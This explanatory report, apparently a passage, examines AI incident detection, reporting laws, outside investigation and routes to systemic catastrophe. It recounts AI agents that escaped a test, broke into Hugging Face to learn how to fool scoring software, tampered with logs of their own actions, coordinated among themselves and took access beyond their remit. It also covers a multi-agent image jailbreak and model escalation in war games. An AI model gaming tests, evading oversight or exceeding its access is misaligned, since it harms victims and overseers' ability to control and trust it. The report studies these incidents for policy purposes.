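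OpenAI took 23 days from the first June alert to recognise its agents' part in the intrusion. The delay on 27 June arose because staff, who had already traced the activity to the test, decided to let it continue. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it a month earlier.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI shut down the affected system on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later, but the agents then found another way out. To prevent the intrusion, OpenAI probably needed to keep testing paused until it understood what the agents had been doing.

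The agents were also slow enough for a person to interrupt. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about five a minute, compared with about 89,000 trades a minute for Knight's router.

By the time Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, each company had half of the evidence. Hugging Face had records of the intruder's actions, and OpenAI had records of its agents' actions. OpenAI at first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim, and Hugging Face had meanwhile contacted the FBI.

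Quicker attribution could still have prevented some harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July. A shared identifier on the agents' traffic might have revealed the source within hours, but only if software outside the agents' control had attached it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

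Australia's government waited much longer to hear of an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI found out. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but OpenAI could have shortened the second only by deciding to report sooner.

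### When the reporting clock starts

Laws on AI incidents mostly address the second kind of delay. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which are the models trained with the most computing power.

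| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | When the clock starts | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident caused by a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread violations, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Awareness of the incident, but the report is due at once when a causal link is established or reasonably likely | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
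| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement of the underlying duties from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 1 January 2026 |
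| New York RAISE Act | A similar safety incident | 72 hours | The developer's determination that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines is counted from the date of the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time. Even if all four rules had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, they would not have brought the news forward. OpenAI recognised its agents' probable role on 20 July and announced it the next day, ahead of even New York's 72-hour deadline.

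These time limits could have made a difference in the Medicare case. With a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have been on time only if it had found out on or after 26 August. With a 72-hour limit, it would have been late if it had found out on any date in August.

If the reporting deadline were counted from the event, companies could not meet it for a fault that took months to surface, and a company that found one late would have a reason to keep quiet. But counting from when a company becomes aware of a fault gives it less reason to look for faults.

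Waiting for an established causal link is even worse, because in many chatbot cases nobody may ever establish one. The EU AI Act avoids this by setting a final deadline that runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and by letting it file an incomplete report first. The code's deadline is easier to delay, because it starts to run only when the company knows that its model was involved. OpenAI knew about the intrusion by 17 July but did not connect it with its agents until three days later.

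Lawmakers could instead count the reporting deadline from the first internal alert later linked to the incident. With a 15-day limit, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, during the intrusion. But nobody knows on the day of an alert whether it will matter, so companies would have to report many harmless ones. Requiring each incident report to list the earlier alerts and what staff did about them would be more practical. A regulator could then see whether a company had been slow to notice.

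The definitions also leave gaps. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tampered with logs of their own actions, so the Hugging Face intrusion arguably, though not clearly, belongs in the fourth category.

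Even a prompt report may not reach the people affected. Under SB 53, companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymised summary each year. A victim in Hugging Face's position would have to learn the source from the company responsible, from its own investigation or through some other law.

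### What companies must record

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The makers of these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Medicare incident, which the government learned of in less than three months, but not for the case of van Terheyden, the Cigna patient whose outside review came seven months after his blood test.

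The Act is also vague about what most logs must contain. It requires systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits to log the input that led to a match. But it requires lending software to log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, which might not include the full loan application. A bank could therefore comply and still be unable to rerun an applicant's case.

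To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a company investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule applies to the investigation, so it should not prevent the company from switching off a dangerous system.

### Independent investigators

Outsiders can correct a company's account only if they have access to the evidence. OpenAI asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

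Their report also changed the explanation for the attack. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. News accounts had said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but METR and Redwood said the agents could already produce answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

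However, OpenAI limited the outside review to 7–13 July. The reviewers did not examine the decision of 27 June or the week it took OpenAI to recognise its agents' work, so the public has only the company's account of both. State officials may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and others have asked it to preserve documents.

METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also run ablation tests, in which they retrain a model without some of that data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts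 first.

Confidentiality is a serious objection to such access. Transcripts can contain users' private conversations, and employees may say less if a plaintiff could use their words in court. US law partly solves this problem for air accident investigations. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause out of civil suits for damages but lets lawyers use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI would encourage employees to speak openly and still let families such as the Raines use the facts.

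Security concerns are harder to judge from outside. Investigators who run a model that has broken out of one test environment need to contain it better than its developer did, and each new person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Investigators can reduce both risks by working on the company's premises, and they can omit from a public report anything that would help an attacker. But a company can also use security as an excuse to withhold information. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's had no code.

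The cost of investigating would be manageable if investigators concentrated on the worst cases. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 incidents at major AI companies. If each took three people two months, investigating them all would take 22 person-years. Large AI companies could afford that, though they might struggle to find enough qualified people with no ties to the companies.

An outside investigator usually arrives after the harm, but an *embedded evaluator* works inside the company and can see problems as they happen. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

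An embedded evaluator might have questioned the decision of 27 June, but only with access to more than the alert. An evaluator who also knew what another team saw in May would have had better grounds to ask for a stop. Reading all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, so evaluators would need software to pick out the important ones. Keeping one person on duty around the clock would take about five people.

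Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and perhaps for pay, may also hesitate to criticise it. They would be more independent if a regulator appointed them and the company could not dismiss them. They would need the right to report a serious incident directly to that regulator, without waiting for the company to agree on the cause.

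## Could late detection and unclear causes lead to a catastrophe?

Knight Capital lost its independence because of a trading fault one morning, but the US stock market opened as usual the next day. A *catastrophe* would kill people on a vast scale or leave a society unable to recover for decades. No automated decision is known to have caused one. A fault that people notice late or misdiagnose would lead to a catastrophe only if several other things also went wrong.

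| Route | How it would unfold | Step with the least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast interaction | Systems react to one another, the harm grows before anyone can stop it, and it spreads to banks or essential services | A brief disruption does lasting damage |
| Correlated failure | Many organisations rely on one model or supplier, one fault hits them all, and essential services stay down | The backups fail too |
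| Accumulation | A system harms a few users or harms each one slightly, nobody can prove the source, and it stays in use for years | A harm too small to notice adds up to a catastrophe |
| Escalation | Software attacks or seems to attack, the other side misreads what happened, and each response provokes a stronger one | Governments retaliate automatically, or before they know the cause |

### Systems that react to one another

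Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competition pushes firms to use trading agents that act much faster than their human overseers. They expect more sudden instability as fast agents spread to other fields.

Gu and colleagues studied how a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents, using only the agents' routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grew very slowly with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents started at one and doubled every minute, for example, it would reach about 33,000 after 15 minutes and pass a million after 20. An overseer who first noticed at 15 minutes, when about 3% of the agents were affected, would have five minutes left.

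Central banks are studying whether AI agents could destabilise financial markets. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in the speech *Agents of change* that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis. She thought it unrealistic for a person to be involved in every action an agent takes, and raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading.

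Breeden also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Euronext cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms said they already used AI agents, but that figure does not measure how many let the agents trade.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). It had also concluded that firms were not yet using AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, The Corporate Law Journal reports in *FPC's April Warning*. In November it was still describing what agents could do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank and its partners are now building a simulated market to observe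 language models acting as portfolio managers.

One early experiment is reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models a task that other researchers had given to 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value, saw how earlier traders had acted, and made a trade. Depending on the set-up, the models followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their clue because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

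The models were therefore less likely to copy one another, but agents can also sell at the same time without copying. Each trader in the experiment had a separate clue, whereas in a real market a thousand agents built on one model might read the same news story and reach the same conclusion at the same moment. Hansen and Lee did not study this case. However, they found that the models made very few rational choices when red stood for a high value and green for a low one, so a habit learned from human writing could mislead many agents at once.

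A severe crash does not have to become a catastrophe if prices recover quickly. A fall that lasts minutes gives lenders little time to demand repayment, whereas one that lasts months can bankrupt lenders and leave sound businesses unable to borrow, as happened in 2008. There is no evidence so far that AI agents would keep prices low for that long, but they would be more dangerous if they set off a crash when banks were already weak.

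### One fault in many places

A *correlated failure* is one in which many systems or users fail together because they share a component, model or rule. Suppose a hospital has three systems, any one of which can keep it running, and each fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in a million days. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared supplier, all three fail together about once in 1,000 days.

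Firms can have good reasons to share a system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is better than each firm's own judgment and nothing unusual happens.

Suppose two firms are each hiring one person from the same three applicants, one excellent and two equally weak. Each firm's recruiters rank the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. Software available to both firms ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

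| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the software | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever its rival does. But if both switch to it, each firm's chance drops from 40.6% to 40%, because a single mistaken ranking now misleads both. With separate recruiters, the second firm might have spotted an applicant the first had overlooked.

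The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Neither paper models a catastrophe. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is relevant here mainly because it shows that competition alone may not preserve a variety of systems, even when every firm would benefit from that variety.

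Using models from different companies gives less variety than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set (33% if chosen at random) and 42% of the time in the other (13% if chosen at random). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

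Some of this agreement is harmless. A wrong option can tempt anyone, and the test's answer key has some mistakes, so good models would agree on those questions and be marked wrong. The percentages also do not show how often two models fail at the same time, which matters more to someone who needs a backup.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so the difficulty was knowing which model to believe. Taking the majority's answer gave 84.3% accuracy, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

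Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models may not have wrongly excluded all of them.

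Shared suppliers are a more immediate danger than shared opinions. The Corporate Law Journal reports that three cloud companies supply 73% of the AI infrastructure that financial firms use. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November 2026 the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason not to depend on one provider of critical software. The CrowdStrike outage showed that one supplier's mistake can disrupt airlines and hospitals on the same morning. But most organisations kept working or recovered within days, and there is little evidence about what would have happened if their backups had also failed.

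### Harms too small to trace

Suppose an assistant with a billion users causes one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. That would be 10,000 deaths a year, or 100,000 in a decade. Annual deaths worldwide would rise by less than 0.02%, and no family could prove that the assistant was responsible.

Even a large long-term holdout could miss the deaths the assistant causes. If the company withheld the assistant from ten million random people, and 5 in 1,000 people normally die each year, about 50,000 of them would die in a year. Chance would typically move that total by more than 200, while withholding the assistant would prevent only 100 deaths. If the assistant were ten times as deadly, the holdout would have about 1,000 fewer deaths, which the company could detect. Undetected harm can therefore be large, but it is limited as long as someone keeps a control group and records deaths.

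Leaded petrol is a real example of harm that accumulates slowly. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. A family could rarely prove that exhaust fumes had harmed a particular child. Studies of groups of people eventually persuaded governments to ban leaded petrol, but by then generations had breathed in the lead.

Information can also deteriorate in small steps. Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions about an article correctly, but after eight rewrites fewer than 60%. Each rewrite lowered that share by only about five percentage points on average, so someone checking one step might have considered the loss acceptable. Newer models would probably do better, and people can still consult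 the original articles if somebody keeps them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the loss of human autonomy as a systemic risk. It cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. If that is right, an AI service could gradually make its own users worse at noticing its mistakes. Researchers have not shown that this effect is large or permanent, and it would have to be both to lead to a catastrophe.

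### Escalation before anyone knows the cause

In *Army of None*, Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which two countries' autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate a clash before their leaders can intervene. He compares it to a flash crash, but notes that no outside party can pause a war for both sides the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone.

Simulations provide the most alarming evidence. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even though peaceful options were available. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play out 21 nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

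These results are a good reason not to give such models command of weapons, but they are poor estimates of how likely a war is. A model may treat an invented crisis as a story that needs a dramatic ending, and real governments have advisers, allies and voters to restrain them.

People have sometimes prevented escalation by waiting. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to respond and no way to find out what had caused the warning. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An automatic response to the same signal could have started a nuclear war.

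Cyberattacks are harder to attribute than missile strikes, but governments have also been slower to retaliate against them. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that Russia aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The US and British governments publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and the US imposed sanctions. Slow attribution did not lead to war in this case because the victims were willing to wait. The danger is greater if a government believes it will lose the ability to respond if it waits, as it might if an attack were disabling its radar or missile controls.

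A government might also choose to remove the delay. Hammond and colleagues point out that a threat to retaliate can be more credible if no person can call it off, which gives rivals a reason to delegate the decision to software. But in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the cyberattacks or conventional clashes that might come first, or prevent faulty software from giving those people a false warning.

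### The case against alarm

The record so far favours the sceptics. Computer-driven market crashes have been brief or recoverable. In 1987, automated selling contributed to a 22.6% fall in the Dow Jones share index in one day, and the index regained its earlier peak within two years. After the 2010 crash, most of the recovery took less than half an hour. Exchanges have since added automatic trading halts, and traders have a strong incentive to buy anything that becomes absurdly cheap.

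Software also leaves better evidence than people do, because investigators can rerun its decisions, which they cannot do with a loan officer's. If companies keep their records, what investigators learn from each failure can make another less likely.

Defenders can also act at machine speed, for example with automatic stops, and Breeden says that the AI tools that find weaknesses in computer systems strengthen security when defenders use them. Hammond and colleagues say that a robust AI system might handle a military crisis better than a person, because it could take in more information quickly and state its own uncertainty more accurately. Competing systems may also fail at different times, because their owners have different customers, data and goals. In the Colombian test, there were few questions that every model got wrong.

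These are strong reasons to doubt that any particular fault will cause a catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence about rare events. If no computer-driven crash has caused a catastrophe in the 39 years since 1987, the rule of 3/n puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at about 8%. The true risk could be far lower, but this record alone is not enough to show that, and it is even weaker evidence about agents that firms have only begun to use.

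Knight's staff discovered that good records do not always help in time. Fast defenders can share the attackers' advantages, but they can also share the system's blind spots. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review shaped the board's advice on oversight. But when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it made some of the same mistakes. A bank that relies on AI monitors should therefore test them on known errors, as it would test human reviewers.

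In cybersecurity, the defenders' advantage depends on how fast they act. Breeden says that open models may lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and that attackers can study a new patch to learn which weakness it fixes. Organisations therefore need to install patches quickly, but installing them everywhere at once risks another outage like CrowdStrike's.

### When an incident becomes irreversible

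Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if it grows with the number of users, can materialise faster than people can respond, or does damage that is permanent or extraordinarily hard to repair. Companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Market crashes and shared suppliers are not on that list, so each company has to judge for itself whether they qualify.

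Some fast, large-scale errors can be reversed. An exchange can cancel a million mistaken trades, for example, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a city. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI agents leave people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. That matters most when the harm can't be undone, so it makes most sense to require a person's approval for irreversible actions, even if this slows the system down.

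A delay in restoring power can also make a repairable fault fatal. Suppose a faulty update cuts the power to a region whose hospitals have generator fuel for three days. If engineers restore the grid in two days, the outage is expensive but most patients survive. If they need ten days, the hospitals lose power for a week, even though the fault and the number of people affected are the same. The repair could take that long because engineers diagnose the fault late, or because the repair crew's phones depend on the same grid.

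Some systems can't recover once they pass a threshold, as when a lake loses its last breeding fish. Hammond and colleagues report simulations in which groups of AI agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. An overseer who waits for proof of which agent took too much may get it only after the collapse, so limiting the total catch is safer than searching for the culprit.

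To help banks recover from failures, Breeden asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing. She also asks whether one bank should be able to provide another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukraine arranged for its banks in 2022. These measures would work even if nobody knew what caused the failure. But they would cost money even in years without a failure, and a bank could find out whether its backup was really separate only by trying to run with the main system switched off.
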